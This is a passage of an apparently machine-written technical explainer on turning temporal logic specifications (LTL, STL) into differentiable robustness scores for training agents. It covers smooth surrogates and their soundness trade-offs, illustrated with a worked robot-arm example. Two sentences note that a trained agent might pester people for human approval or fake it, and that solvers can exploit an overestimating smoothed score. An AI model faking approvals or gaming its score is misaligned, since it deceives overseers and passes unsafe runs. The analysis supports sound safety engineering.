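# Making temporal behavioral specifications differentiable for training AI agents

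## What does it mean to score a rule over time?

A temporal specification is a rule about the order or timing of what a system does, such as "stay below the speed limit at all times" or "never deploy the code until the tests have passed". Computer scientists have written such rules in formal languages since the 1970s, mostly to check whether programs follow them, which gives a yes or a no. That answer is too coarse for training an AI agent, because most training methods change the agent in small steps, and a small step rarely turns a no into a yes. Researchers in control and robotics therefore use a number, the *robustness*, which measures how far a run is from breaking the rule or how badly it has broken it. The specification is differentiable if this number changes smoothly with the agent's behavior, so that calculus can be used to find which direction to change the behavior in.

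### The language of the rules

A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of an agent's states or actions, $s_1, \dots, s_T$, such as a robot arm's position every tenth of a second. A trajectory of discrete events, such as a language model's tool calls, is usually called a *trace*. A *predicate* is a basic condition that holds or fails at a single moment, such as "the arm is outside the zone".

Temporal operators turn predicates into rules about whole trajectories. *Always* $\varphi$, written $\mathbf{G}\varphi$, holds if $\varphi$ holds at every moment. *Eventually* $\varphi$, written $\mathbf{F}\varphi$, holds if $\varphi$ holds at some moment. $\varphi$ *until* $\psi$, written $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$, holds if $\psi$ holds at some moment and $\varphi$ holds at every moment before it. A moment when $\psi$ holds is called a *witness*, because it could make the formula true.

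The best-known language of this kind is linear temporal logic (LTL), which goes back to Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*. Pnueli had in mind programs such as operating systems, which run without halting, so that nobody can define their correctness by the output they finally produce. He described an execution as a sequence of states and reasoned about it with two operators, $\mathbf{F}$ and $\mathbf{G}$. With these he could already write $\mathbf{G}(p \rightarrow \mathbf{F}q)$: whenever a request $p$ arrives, a response $q$ eventually follows. Until is older than his paper. Hans Kamp introduced it in a 1968 doctoral dissertation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* entry, and LTL in its present form includes it. The entry's own example is a messaging rule: every message that goes out will eventually get an acknowledgment, and until then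 the system will not mark it as sent. In symbols,

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\mathsf{Sent} \rightarrow (\neg\mathsf{MarkedSent}\ \mathbf{U}\ \mathsf{AckReturned})).$$

LTL deals with order and leaves out duration. Pnueli noted that one might also ask whether a system responds within ten milliseconds or ten seconds, and set the question aside. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Ničković introduced in 2004, covers it. Its operators carry time windows, and its predicates are inequalities over real-valued signals such as a voltage or a distance. One of their examples concerns a signal $x$ that must always stay below 6 in absolute value. Whenever a trigger rises, $|x|$ must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300. The second requirement becomes

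$$\mathbf{G}\,(\mathsf{trigger\ rises} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,600]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,300]}\,(|x| < 1)).$$

STL is useful for training because it works with real values. Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone (2020) point out in *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* that LTL does not fit gradient-based methods because it operates on discrete states. In STL, the score of a rule about distances can change when a distance grows by a millimeter.

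### From a verdict to a number

In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010), Donzé and Maler explained that a true-or-false verdict on the inequality $x \le c$ leaves out how far the signal is from $c$. A signal slightly above $c$ and a signal far above it both count as violations, and a narrow pass counts the same as a comfortable one. Fainekos and Pappas had made a similar point in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009). They compared two signals that obey the rule that if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. One signal barely obeys the rule, and a little bounded noise makes it fail.

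Fainekos and Pappas treated every possible signal as a point in a space, where the distance between two signals is the largest gap between them at any moment. The signals that obey a rule form a region of this space. A signal's *robustness degree* is its distance from the edge of that region, positive inside and negative outside. In general there is no explicit description of the region to measure against, so they added a second value that can be computed from the signal alone by working through the formula piece by piece. Donzé and Maler restated this recursive value for STL, and most later papers use "robustness" to refer to it.

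The recursion starts from predicates in the form $f(s_t) \ge 0$. The number $f(s_t)$ is the *predicate margin*: for a speed limit of 50 it is 50 minus the current speed, positive under the limit and negative over it. Write $\rho_t(\varphi)$ for the robustness of $\varphi$ at moment $t$, and let $I$ be the operator's time window. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho_t(f \ge 0) &= f(s_t), \qquad \rho_t(\neg\varphi) = -\rho_t(\varphi),\\
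\rho_t(\varphi \wedge \psi) &= \min\{\rho_t(\varphi), \rho_t(\psi)\}, \qquad \rho_t(\varphi \vee \psi) = \max\{\rho_t(\varphi), \rho_t(\psi)\},\\
\rho_t(\mathbf{G}_I\varphi) &= \min_{j \in I} \rho_{t+j}(\varphi), \qquad \rho_t(\mathbf{F}_I\varphi) = \max_{j \in I} \rho_{t+j}(\varphi),\\
\rho_t(\varphi\,\mathbf{U}_I\,\psi) &= \max_{j \in I}\ \min\Big\{\rho_{t+j}(\psi),\ \min_{0 \le i \le j} \rho_{t+i}(\varphi)\Big\}.
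\end{aligned}
$$

"And" holds only when both parts hold, so its value is the lower of the two, and "always" is an "and" over moments. "Or" and "eventually" hold if at least one part or moment succeeds, so they take the highest value. The last line combines the two ideas. For each candidate witness $j$, it takes the lower of two numbers, the margin of $\psi$ at $j$ and the smallest margin of $\varphi$ from the start up to $j$. The robustness is the highest of these values over all the witnesses.

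Nested rules are scored the same way. For "within 600 time units $|x|$ drops below 1 and stays there for 300", we find the smallest value of $1 - |x|$ over the 300 units following each possible starting time. The score is the largest of these values. The last possible starting time is at 600 units, and its window ends 300 units later, so with one sample per unit this part of the rule has a *horizon*, the number of time steps over which it is evaluated, of about 900.

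A positive result means that the trajectory obeys the rule and a negative one means that it breaks it, so the sign recovers the original verdict. Fainekos and Pappas leave the verdict open at exactly zero, since the value doesn't determine whether the edge belongs to the region. Many later papers count zero as a pass.

The size of the robustness value $r$ also guarantees that changing every margin at every moment by less than $|r|$ cannot flip the verdict. The recursive value may understate how far the signal can move before the verdict flips, but it never overstates it. Fainekos and Pappas show this with a signal that sits at 0 and a rule that it must always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The margin to the nearer edge is 1 for each interval, so the robustness is 1, yet the signal would have to move by 2 to leave both. For a signal that obeys a rule built only from "and"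 and "always", the robustness equals the distance the signal can move. The two can differ for rules that use "until", because it contains a maximum.

The robustness score does not account for differences in units. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020) uses the standard test problem of a cart that balances a pole, with the rule that the cart must always stay within 0.1 of the center and the pole within 12 degrees of vertical. The position margin can never exceed 0.1, so neither can the robustness, however upright the pole stands. Because a minimum compares raw numbers, the choice of units partly determines which condition dominates the score.

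The score can also miss differences in timing. Donzé and Maler draw three signals that satisfy "$x$ is positive at some moment in the window" and reach the same peak, so they get the same score. One stays positive for a large part of the window, another has a single short spike, and the third becomes positive just before the window ends. The paper defines a separate measure, *time robustness*, for how far one can shift events earlier or later before the verdict changes.

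### "Never do X until Y"

The obvious translation of "never do X until Y" is $\neg X\ \mathbf{U}\ Y$, and it is usually wrong. This *strong until* requires Y to happen. Suppose the rule is never to deploy until a reviewer approves, and the reviewer is away all day. A coding agent that waits has done nothing wrong in the ordinary sense of the instruction, but strong until counts its day as a violation. What people normally mean is the *weak until*, which also accepts a run in which X never happens:

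$$(\neg X\ \mathbf{U}\ Y)\ \vee\ \mathbf{G}\,\neg X.$$

The messaging rule above is an exception. It promises that the acknowledgment will come, so strong until is the right reading there.

Let $a_t$ be the margin of "not X" at moment $t$ and $b_t$ the margin of Y. Over a run of $T$ moments the two scores are

$$\rho_{\text{strong}} = \max_{1 \le j \le T} \min\Big\{b_j,\ \min_{1 \le i \le j} a_i\Big\}, \qquad \rho_{\text{weak}} = \max\Big\{\rho_{\text{strong}},\ \min_{1 \le i \le T} a_i\Big\}.$$

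Weak until never scores lower than strong until, and the choice between them matters when someone trains an agent on the score. Under strong until, an agent can raise its score by making Y happen. That is useful if Y means picking up a part, but less so if Y means a human's approval, which the agent might pester people for or try to fake. Under weak until, an agent can pass by doing nothing, which is a case of *vacuous satisfaction*.

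A smaller ambiguity is whether "not X" must still hold at the step where Y comes true. In the formulas here it must, because the inner minimum runs up to and including $j$. Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *SparseMax-∂STL*, define until this way, and so do Leung and colleagues. Kapoor and colleagues stop just before $j$, which allows the agent to do X when Y comes true. Donzé and Maler use the inclusive version for the true-or-false semantics and the other for the robustness. Fainekos and Pappas treat the two as separate operators, "matching" and "non-matching" until. The difference will seldom matter for a robot sampled a hundred times a second, but it can determine whether a trace satisfies the rule if a single step can contain both the approval and the deployment.

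### Five moments, worked through

Damera and colleagues give a good case for strong until. A robot arm is to hand a part to a person, and it must stay out of the zone into which the person reaches until it has picked up the part. Let X be "the arm is in the zone" and Y "the arm holds the part". The margin of "not X" could be the distance to the zone's edge in meters, and the margin of Y the reading of a grip sensor minus the threshold for a firm hold. Here is an invented run of five moments:

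| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of "not X" | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Margin of Y | −1 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Smallest "not X" margin so far | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Lower of the two (value of the witness) | −1 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The arm has a firm hold from moment 4, but at moment 3, before the pick, it was 10 centimeters inside the zone. The running minimum is therefore −0.1 for every witness from moment 3 onward. The strong-until robustness is the highest value in the bottom row, −0.1, so the run breaks the rule. Weak until also gives −0.1, because the smallest "not X" margin of the whole run is −0.1.

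If the arm instead passes 15 centimeters outside the zone at moment 3, the third "not X" margin rises from −0.1 to 0.15. The smallest margin so far is then 0.15 from moment 3 onward, and the values for the five witnesses are −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.15. The robustness is the largest of these, 0.15, which comes from moment 5. The arm already had the part at moment 4, but its grip was weaker then, so the margin was smaller.

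Weak and strong until give different scores if the arm follows the repaired path but never gets hold of the part, so that the Y margin is −1 throughout. Strong until drops to −1, while weak until stays at 0.15. The score can also depend on whether "not X" must hold at the moment of Y. In a run with the original grip readings and the repair at moment 3, the arm might enter the zone exactly as it picks the part, with "not X" margins of −0.3 and −0.4 at moments 4 and 5. If "not X" has to hold only *before* the pick, moment 4 is a good witness and the score is 0.1. If it has to hold *at* the pick too, moment 4 falls to −0.3, the best witness is moment 3 at −0.2, and the same run is a violation.

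### Why training needs the number

An agent's *policy* is the function, usually a neural network, that chooses its actions. The network contains many adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$. Training also needs a *loss* $L$, a single number that gets smaller as the behavior gets better. The negative of the robustness can serve as the loss. The *gradient* $\nabla_\theta L$ lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters against the gradient, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$, with a small step size $\eta$. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, usually uses a *reward* instead of a loss, and training tries to raise it.

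A pass-or-fail score makes a poor loss. Almost everywhere, a tiny change in behavior doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction. Trial-and-error learning has a similar problem, because every attempt earns the same reward until the first success. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) recommends robustness to learning algorithms for this reason, as a more descriptive reward than true or false. In another of Kapoor and colleagues' test problems, a car sits in a valley and must eventually reach the top of the right-hand hill, at position 0.4. A run that gets as far as 0.3 has a robustness of −0.1, and a run that gets only to 0.1 has −0.3, so robustness shows which failed run came closer. Because "eventually" takes the maximum over the run, rolling back up the left-hand hill first to gain speed doesn't lower the robustness.

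The five moments show how the exact robustness score changes when only the third "not X" margin varies and the other nine keep their original values. Between −0.6 and 0.2, the score equals that margin, so every centimeter farther from the zone raises the score by a centimeter. Above 0.2, the score stays at 0.2 because the second moment is now the tightest. Below −0.6, it stays at −0.6 because the arm is so deep in the zone at moment 3 that the best witness is moment 2, when the arm was still outside but had not yet picked up the part. A gradient step would then move the pick earlier and do nothing about the incursion. At both corners the derivative jumps between 0 and 1, which is one reason gradient-based methods usually replace the exact minimum and maximum with smooth approximations.

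## How is the score made smooth, and what is lost?

A minimum or maximum returns just one of its inputs, so a trajectory's exact robustness usually equals one predicate margin at one moment, however long the trajectory is. In the robot arm's five-moment run, ten margins go into the score of −0.1, but only the third "not X" margin affects it. The score's derivative with respect to each of the other nine is zero. Leung and colleagues warn that such zeros can cause numerical problems when a formula nests several minima and maxima, and that one noisy reading can determine the score.

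A *mixed-integer program* can optimize the exact score without gradients. It gives the solver a yes-or-no variable for every predicate at every time step, and the solver searches over the combinations. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, explain that the computation grows exponentially with the number of these variables, and that the encoding needs linear dynamics and linear predicates. For a single 15-step route past two regions and an obstacle, Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, needed 70 yes-or-no variables and 95 continuous ones, and they first had to replace the robot's real dynamics with a linear model. This method is poorly suited to neural networks, so people training them usually replace each minimum and maximum with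 a *smooth surrogate*, a differentiable function that stays close to it. The problem still has local optima, where gradient methods can get stuck.

### From a formula to a graph

A formula such as $\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{G}(\varphi \wedge \psi)$ is a tree, with "eventually" at the top, then "always", then "and", and the two predicates at the bottom. STLCG, the software of Leung and colleagues, turns this tree into a *computation graph*, in which numbers flow from the predicates up to the top. Each node takes in a list with one number per moment and returns another list. The returned list's entry for moment $t$ is the robustness of that part of the formula, evaluated from $t$ onward. The nodes pass whole lists because "eventually always" depends on the value of "always" at every starting moment.

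STLCG is written for PyTorch, a deep-learning library with automatic differentiation. PyTorch records each arithmetic operation during the forward pass and applies the chain rule during the backward pass, so the user never has to derive a gradient by hand. It handles a temporal rule as more arithmetic after the last layer of the network.

To evaluate "eventually, within the next two steps" on the signal 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 1, STLCG starts at the last moment and works backward. It keeps the two most recently read values in memory, much as a recurrent neural network carries a hidden state, and at each moment takes the maximum of those two and the current value. The result, in the original order, is 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 1. "Always" works the same way with a minimum. Each of these operators needs only one pass through the signal, but "until" needs a separate pass for each moment when its second condition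 might hold, so the amount of computation can grow with the square of the signal's length.

Near the end of a run, the window extends past the data. STLCG fills the gap by repeating the last value. Suppose a rule requires a firm grip between one and three steps from now, and the recording ends now. If the arm's grip is firm at the last recorded step, this padding counts the requirement as met, while padding with a large negative number would count it as failed. *Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks* (Matheu, Damera and colleagues, 2026) treats the missing steps as unknown and smooths the probability of a true, unknown or false verdict instead of the margin.

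Working backward one step at a time is slow on graphics processors, which are fast when they can do many operations at once. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses masks, as transformers do to control which positions attend to which. For a signal of eight values, STLCG++ makes eight copies, one for each starting moment, and arranges them as columns. If the window runs from one to three steps ahead, the mask for column $t$ overwrites everything except entries $t+1$ to $t+3$ with a large negative number, so that only those entries can be the maximum. The software then takes the maximum of each column, for all eight columns at once. This takes more memory, because the array grows with the square of the signal's length. STLCG++ can also soften the edges of the window, so that an optimizer can adjust the time bounds by gradient descent.

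Code like this is easy to get wrong, especially for nested time windows. For *GradSTL*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) wrote the smoothed robustness and its derivative in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They proved that the derivative is correct and had Isabelle generate the executable code. Unlike STLCG and STLCG++, GradSTL accepts samples at irregular intervals. In their test, 500 optimization steps turned a path that ran through furniture in a sickroom into one on which a robot fetches medicine, takes it to the patient and returns to its dock.

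### Log-sum-exp

All three systems can use *log-sum-exp* (LSE) as the surrogate. For values $z_1, \dots, z_m$ and a sharpness $\beta > 0$,

$$\widetilde{\max}(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^m e^{\beta z_i}, \qquad \widetilde{\min}(z) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^m e^{-\beta z_i}.$$

The exponentials make the largest value dominate the first sum and the smallest value dominate the second. The other values still contribute a little, which makes the result smooth but slightly inaccurate. The smoothed maximum exceeds the true one by at most $\log m/\beta$, and the smoothed minimum is below the true one by at most the same amount. The error is largest when all the values are equal. With a thousand samples, an error of at most 0.01 requires a sharpness of about 690, and at that sharpness the gradient changes almost as abruptly as that of the exact function. Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues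 say it is common to start training with a low sharpness and raise it over time.

The direction of the error matters because a score that is too low can reject a good run but never pass a bad one. A surrogate $\tilde\rho$ is *sound* if $\tilde\rho \ge 0$ guarantees that the trajectory kept the rule. Some papers, including those by Varnai and Dimarogonas and by Mehdipour and colleagues, use "sound" more strictly, to mean that the sign agrees with the exact verdict in both directions. LSE is safe for a rule built only from "and" and "always", because its score is never too high. "Or", "eventually" and "until" contain maxima, which LSE overestimates.

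The five-moment run, in which the arm entered the zone before it held the part, shows the effect. The "not X" margins were 0.5, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and the Y margins −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. We use LSE with $\beta = 3$ for every minimum and maximum. The witness at moment 4 needs the minimum of its own Y margin, 0.1, and the first four "not X" margins:

$$-\tfrac{1}{3}\log\left(e^{-0.3} + e^{-1.5} + e^{-0.6} + e^{0.3} + e^{-0.9}\right) = -\tfrac{1}{3}\log 3.269 \approx -0.39.$$

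The other witnesses work the same way:

| Witness at moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | −1 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| LSE value $v_j$ | −1.00 | −0.64 | −0.46 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| $e^{3v_j}$ | 0.049 | 0.147 | 0.254 | 0.306 | 0.309 |

The outer maximum adds up the bottom row, which comes to 1.064, and the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\log 1.064 \approx +0.02.$$

All five witnesses are negative, and so is the exact robustness, yet the smoothed score is positive.

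The cause is a tie between the witnesses at moments 4 and 5, which both come after the incursion and have the exact value −0.1. When $n$ values tie for the maximum, LSE adds at least $\log n/\beta$, which is 0.23 for two values at this sharpness. In the smoothed version, witnesses 4 and 5 together give −0.16. Adding witness 3 raises this to −0.05, and adding witness 2 raises it to just above zero, even though the arm had nothing in its grip at moment 2.

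More ties increase the error. If the arm stands still for another five moments with the same margins as at moment 5, the exact robustness stays at −0.1, but the LSE score rises to about +0.28. Weak until adds one more maximum to the formula, and its LSE score on the original five moments is +0.12.

A higher sharpness corrects the sign for this run: the strong-until score is −0.005 at $\beta = 5$ and −0.03 at $\beta = 10$. But no single sharpness is enough for every run. Damera and colleagues prove that if $n$ witnesses tie at an exact value of $-\delta$, and the inner minima are off by at most $e$, the smoothed score is at least

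$$-\delta - e + \frac{\log n}{\beta}.$$

The tie is complete when the worst violation happens before the time window for Y opens and Y then holds throughout the window, because every witness in the window then has the same value. This is an ordinary situation, in which a robot cuts a corner, arrives early and waits. In one simulation, a wheeled robot cuts 1.5 centimeters into a forbidden disk and then sits in its target region for the whole window, so 21 witnesses tie. With the sharpness set to keep the error of each operator below 10 centimeters, the LSE score is +0.024 meters. For a simulated arm with 51 tied witnesses, the exact robustness is −0.05 and the LSE score is +0.023. A solver that accepts any non-negative score would accept both runs, and solvers can learn to exploit this error.

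STLCG's other built-in option has the same weakness. It replaces each maximum with the weighted average $\sum_i z_i e^{\beta z_i} / \sum_i e^{\beta z_i}$, and each minimum with the same formula using $-\beta$ in the exponents. An average is never below the smallest value, so the smooth minimum can be too high but never too low. Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2023), in *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic*, show that a positive score from this pair of approximations does not guarantee satisfaction. For the five moments at $\beta = 3$, with each witness computed as one minimum over all its margins, the pair gives a score of +0.03.

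Even a formally verified smooth score can be positive for a run that broke the rule. GradSTL applies log-sum-exp to two values at a time, which gives the same result as applying it to all of them together. Chevallier and colleagues prove a soundness theorem, but only in the limit where the smoothing vanishes. At any fixed sharpness, the verification shows that the code computes the formula correctly, not that a positive score means the run kept the rule.

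### Surrogates that stay below the exact score

The most direct repair is to use surrogates that never exceed the exact minimum or maximum. The smoothed score of the whole formula then cannot exceed its exact robustness, so if the score is non-negative, the exact robustness is too. Negation can break this guarantee, because changing the sign of an underestimate turns it into an overestimate. The usual solution is to rewrite the formula so that "not" applies only to predicates, for instance by replacing "not always $\varphi$" with "eventually not $\varphi$".

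The LSE minimum already errs downward. The LSE maximum does too after we subtract its largest possible error:

$$\widetilde{\max}(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^m e^{\beta z_i} - \frac{\log m}{\beta}.$$

This *shifted LSE* is never above the true maximum and at most $(\log m)/\beta$ below it. For the five moments, the correction is $(\log 5)/3 \approx 0.54$, which lowers the score from +0.02 to −0.52.

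Gilpin and colleagues keep the LSE minimum and use the weighted average only for the maximum, where averaging errs in the safe direction. Their *softmax-mean* measure is smooth and sound at every sharpness, and it gives the five moments −0.47. Its error at a maximum depends on the data, however. With the values sorted from the largest, $a_1$, to the smallest, $a_m$, the bound is

$$\max(a) - \widetilde{\max}(a) \le \frac{a_1 - a_m}{1 + e^{\beta(a_1 - a_2)}/(m-1)}.$$

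If the two largest values tie among many others, this is nearly the whole distance between the best and worst values. The weighted average can also fall when one of its inputs improves. At $\beta = 3$, the smoothed maximum of 0 and −1 is −0.05, but raising the −1 to −0.5 lowers it to −0.09, because the second value gets more weight as it approaches the first.

Damera and colleagues published the newest of these surrogates in October 2026. It starts from another way of writing a maximum. Give each value a non-negative weight $p_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and look for the largest weighted average. The answer is the maximum, with all the weight on the largest value. Their version subtracts a penalty for concentrating the weight:

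$$M_\gamma(z) = \max_{p}\Big(\sum_i p_i z_i - \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_i p_i^2\Big).$$

The best weights are $p_i = \max(z_i - \theta, 0)/\gamma$, where the threshold $\theta$ makes them add up to 1. Machine-learning researchers call this map *sparsemax*, because every value at or below the threshold gets a weight of exactly zero. Two constant shifts then put the surrogates on the safe side:

$$\widetilde{\max}(z) = M_\gamma(z) + \frac{\gamma}{2m}, \qquad \widetilde{\min}(z) = -M_\gamma(-z) - \frac{\gamma}{2}.$$

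Each lies below the exact value by at most $\frac{\gamma}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)$. This bound stays below $\gamma/2$ for any number of samples, whereas the LSE bound grows with $\log m$. The errors add up along a path through the graph, and an "until" contributes two, one from the inner minimum and one from the outer maximum. With $\gamma = 1$, the score of the five moments can therefore be at most 0.82 too low. It is −0.38, which is 0.28 too low. The guarantee covers only the sampled moments, so a robot could still clip a corner between two samples.

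### Surrogates built from averages

Mehdipour and colleagues took a different approach. Their *arithmetic-geometric mean* (AGM) robustness averages over all the inputs and first checks whether the condition holds, so that the sign is always right. For "and", with all values scaled to lie between −1 and 1,

$$A(\rho_1, \dots, \rho_m) = \begin{cases} \left(\prod_i (1 + \rho_i)\right)^{1/m} - 1 & \text{if every } \rho_i > 0,\\[2pt] \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \min(\rho_i, 0) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

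"Or" is $-A(-\rho_1, \dots, -\rho_m)$, and "always" and "eventually" apply the same formulas over time. Because of the averaging, a run scores higher when it satisfies the rule at many moments and by wide margins. But the score jumps where the formula switches between its two cases. If one margin is 1 and the other approaches zero from above, the score approaches $\sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.41$, then drops to 0 when the second margin reaches zero. This jump is at the boundary between keeping and breaking the rule, where an optimizer often ends up.

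The *generalized-mean* robustness, which Damera and colleagues use for comparison, replaces these averages with power means. "And" becomes

$$\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \rho_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} \text{ if every } \rho_i > 0, \qquad -\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_i |\min(\rho_i, 0)|^q\Big)^{1/q} \text{ otherwise,}$$

with the geometric mean at $p = 0$. For $p \le 0$ the jump disappears, but a corner remains. With two margins, one of them comfortably positive and the other crossing zero, the slope at $p = -10$ and $q = 10$ changes from about 0.93 to 1.07. At $p = 0$ it becomes infinite as the margin approaches zero from above.

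The sign of an averaged score is reliable, but its size isn't. When Damera and colleagues' wheeled robot passes the forbidden disk with 0.3 meters of clearance, the exact robustness is 0.3, but the generalized mean with $p = 0$ and $q = 1$ gives 1.69. A user who asks for a score of at least 0.2 would therefore learn only that the robot stayed outside the disk, not how far outside.

### Why no surrogate has everything

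Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that these trade-offs are unavoidable because no operator $A$ for "and" can be sound, idempotent, and smooth everywhere at once. *Idempotent* means that combining a value with itself returns that value, $A(\rho, \rho) = \rho$.

The proof for two inputs takes only a few lines. Let $\rho_1$ be slightly negative and $\rho_2$ positive. One condition fails, so soundness requires $A(\rho_1, \rho_2) < 0$. Now let $\rho_1$ rise to zero. Because $A$ is continuous, $A(0, \rho_2) \le 0$ for every positive $\rho_2$. Idempotence gives $A(0, 0) = 0$, so $A$ does not increase when $\rho_2$ grows from zero while $\rho_1$ stays at zero, and

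$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial \rho_2}(0, 0) \le 0.$$

The same argument with the inputs swapped gives $\partial A/\partial \rho_1 \le 0$ at that point. For a smooth function, raising both inputs by a small amount $h$ changes the output by about $h$ times the sum of the two derivatives, which is zero or negative. But idempotence requires $A(h, h) = h$, which is positive, so the three properties cannot all hold.

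Varnai and Dimarogonas use soundness in its strict, two-way sense, which makes both derivatives exactly zero. The argument here needs only one-way soundness, so even an operator that is smooth and sound in this weaker sense cannot be idempotent.

Sparsemax does not contradict the result because it gives up idempotence. Its minimum of two equal values $\rho$ is $\rho - \gamma/4$ rather than $\rho$. The LSE minimum, which both the shifted LSE and the softmax-mean measure use, also gives up idempotence, returning $\rho - \log 2/\beta$. Along the line where one input is $t$ and the other is $-t$, the exact minimum is $-|t|$, which has a sharp peak at zero. A smooth curve that stays below it cannot touch the peak. The exact maximum is $|t|$, which has a sharp valley that a smooth curve can touch from below. This is why the shifted LSE and sparsemax are exact for a maximum of equal values, while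 their minima must fall short. The shortfall can reject good runs. For two margins of 0.1, the LSE minimum at $\beta = 3$ is −0.13, although both conditions hold.

The AGM and generalized means keep soundness and idempotence and give up smoothness at the boundary. Varnai and Dimarogonas also give up some smoothness, but in a different place. Their own operator has a continuous gradient wherever a single input is the lowest, including where that input crosses zero. With $r_i = (\rho_i - \rho_{\min})/\rho_{\min}$ and a parameter $\nu > 0$, it is

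$$\frac{\sum_i \rho_{\min}\, e^{(1+\nu) r_i}}{\sum_i e^{\nu r_i}} \text{ if } \rho_{\min} < 0, \qquad \frac{\sum_i \rho_i\, e^{-\nu r_i}}{\sum_i e^{-\nu r_i}} \text{ if } \rho_{\min} > 0,$$

and zero if $\rho_{\min} = 0$. It has an odd side effect. Hold one margin at −1 and set $\nu = 3$. As the other margin rises from −1 to −0.8, the score improves from −1 to −0.94, but by the time it reaches 0 the score has slipped back to −0.97. The authors show that this kind of reversal is unavoidable for any operator with all the properties on their longer wish list.

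Uzun, Elango and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures*, get a correct sign in both directions and a continuous gradient everywhere. Their "and", with equal weights, is

$$\Big(\epsilon^m + \prod_i \max(\rho_i, 0)^2\Big)^{\frac{1}{2m}} - \Big(\epsilon^p + \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \min(\rho_i, 0)^{2p}\Big)^{\frac{1}{2p}},$$

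where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number and $p$ is a positive integer. It pays with idempotence, and most heavily near the boundary. With $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, two margins of 0.5 score 0.49, which is close. Two margins of 0.001 score about 0.00000025, so in that region the score is almost flat.

The table compares the main options. The last column shows the result of each on the five-moment run, with $\beta = 3$ for the exponential surrogates and $\gamma = 1$ for sparsemax. For the two means, each witness is the "and" of two values, its Y margin and the "always" over its history.

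| Surrogate | Largest error at a maximum of $m$ values | Sound? | Gives up | Five-moment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum and maximum | 0 | yes | smoothness | −0.10 |
| LSE | $\log m/\beta$ too high | no | soundness, idempotence | +0.02 |
| Shifted LSE | $\log m/\beta$ too low | yes | idempotence | −0.52 |
| Softmax-mean | too low, depends on the values | yes | idempotence | −0.47 |
| AGM | depends on the values | yes | smoothness | −0.17 |
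| Generalized mean ($p=0$, $q=1$) | depends on the values | yes | smoothness | −0.07 |
| Sparsemax | $\frac{\gamma}{2}(1 - \frac{1}{m})$ too low | yes | idempotence | −0.38 |

The last column can't be used to rank the surrogates, because $\beta = 3$ and $\gamma = 1$ allow different errors. Damera and colleagues compared the shifted LSE and sparsemax at the same worst-case error per operator, and sparsemax was more pessimistic. On the run with a clearance of 0.3 meters, the shifted LSE certified 0.258 meters and sparsemax 0.214. On the simulated arm's violating runs, their scores were too low by 0.13 and 0.17, respectively. A solver that requires a non-negative score will also reject a run that satisfies the rule by a margin smaller than such an error, which can leave it with no acceptable plan in a tight workspace. The advantage of sparsemax is that its gradient stays on the violating moments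 however long the run gets.

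## Which moments does the gradient correct?

By the chain rule, the gradient of any smoothed score is a weighted sum over the moments of the trajectory,

$$\nabla_u \tilde\rho = \sum_t \pi_t\, \nabla_u\, g_t.$$

Here $u$ is the agent's actions, $g_t$ is the predicate margin at moment $t$, and $\pi_t$ is that moment's *gradient weight*. With several predicates, the sum runs over all of them. Each $\nabla_u\, g_t$ is the direction that increases $g_t$ fastest, and the weights determine how much each direction contributes to the sum. A surrogate with the right sign can therefore still lead an optimizer to correct the wrong moments.

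### Progress that goes unrewarded

Exact robustness usually depends on a single moment. Suppose the arm in the five-moment run had been 10 centimeters inside the zone at moment 2 as well as at moment 3. A new attempt that stays out at moment 2 but not at moment 3 fixes half of the violation, but it still scores −0.1 because moment 3 is as bad as before. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this the *shadowing problem*. It especially hinders trial-and-error learning, where the algorithm finds improvements only by trying variations and comparing their scores. Uzun and colleagues, using terms from the literature, call it *locality* when the score depends on a single moment and *masking* when it depends on a single part of the formula.

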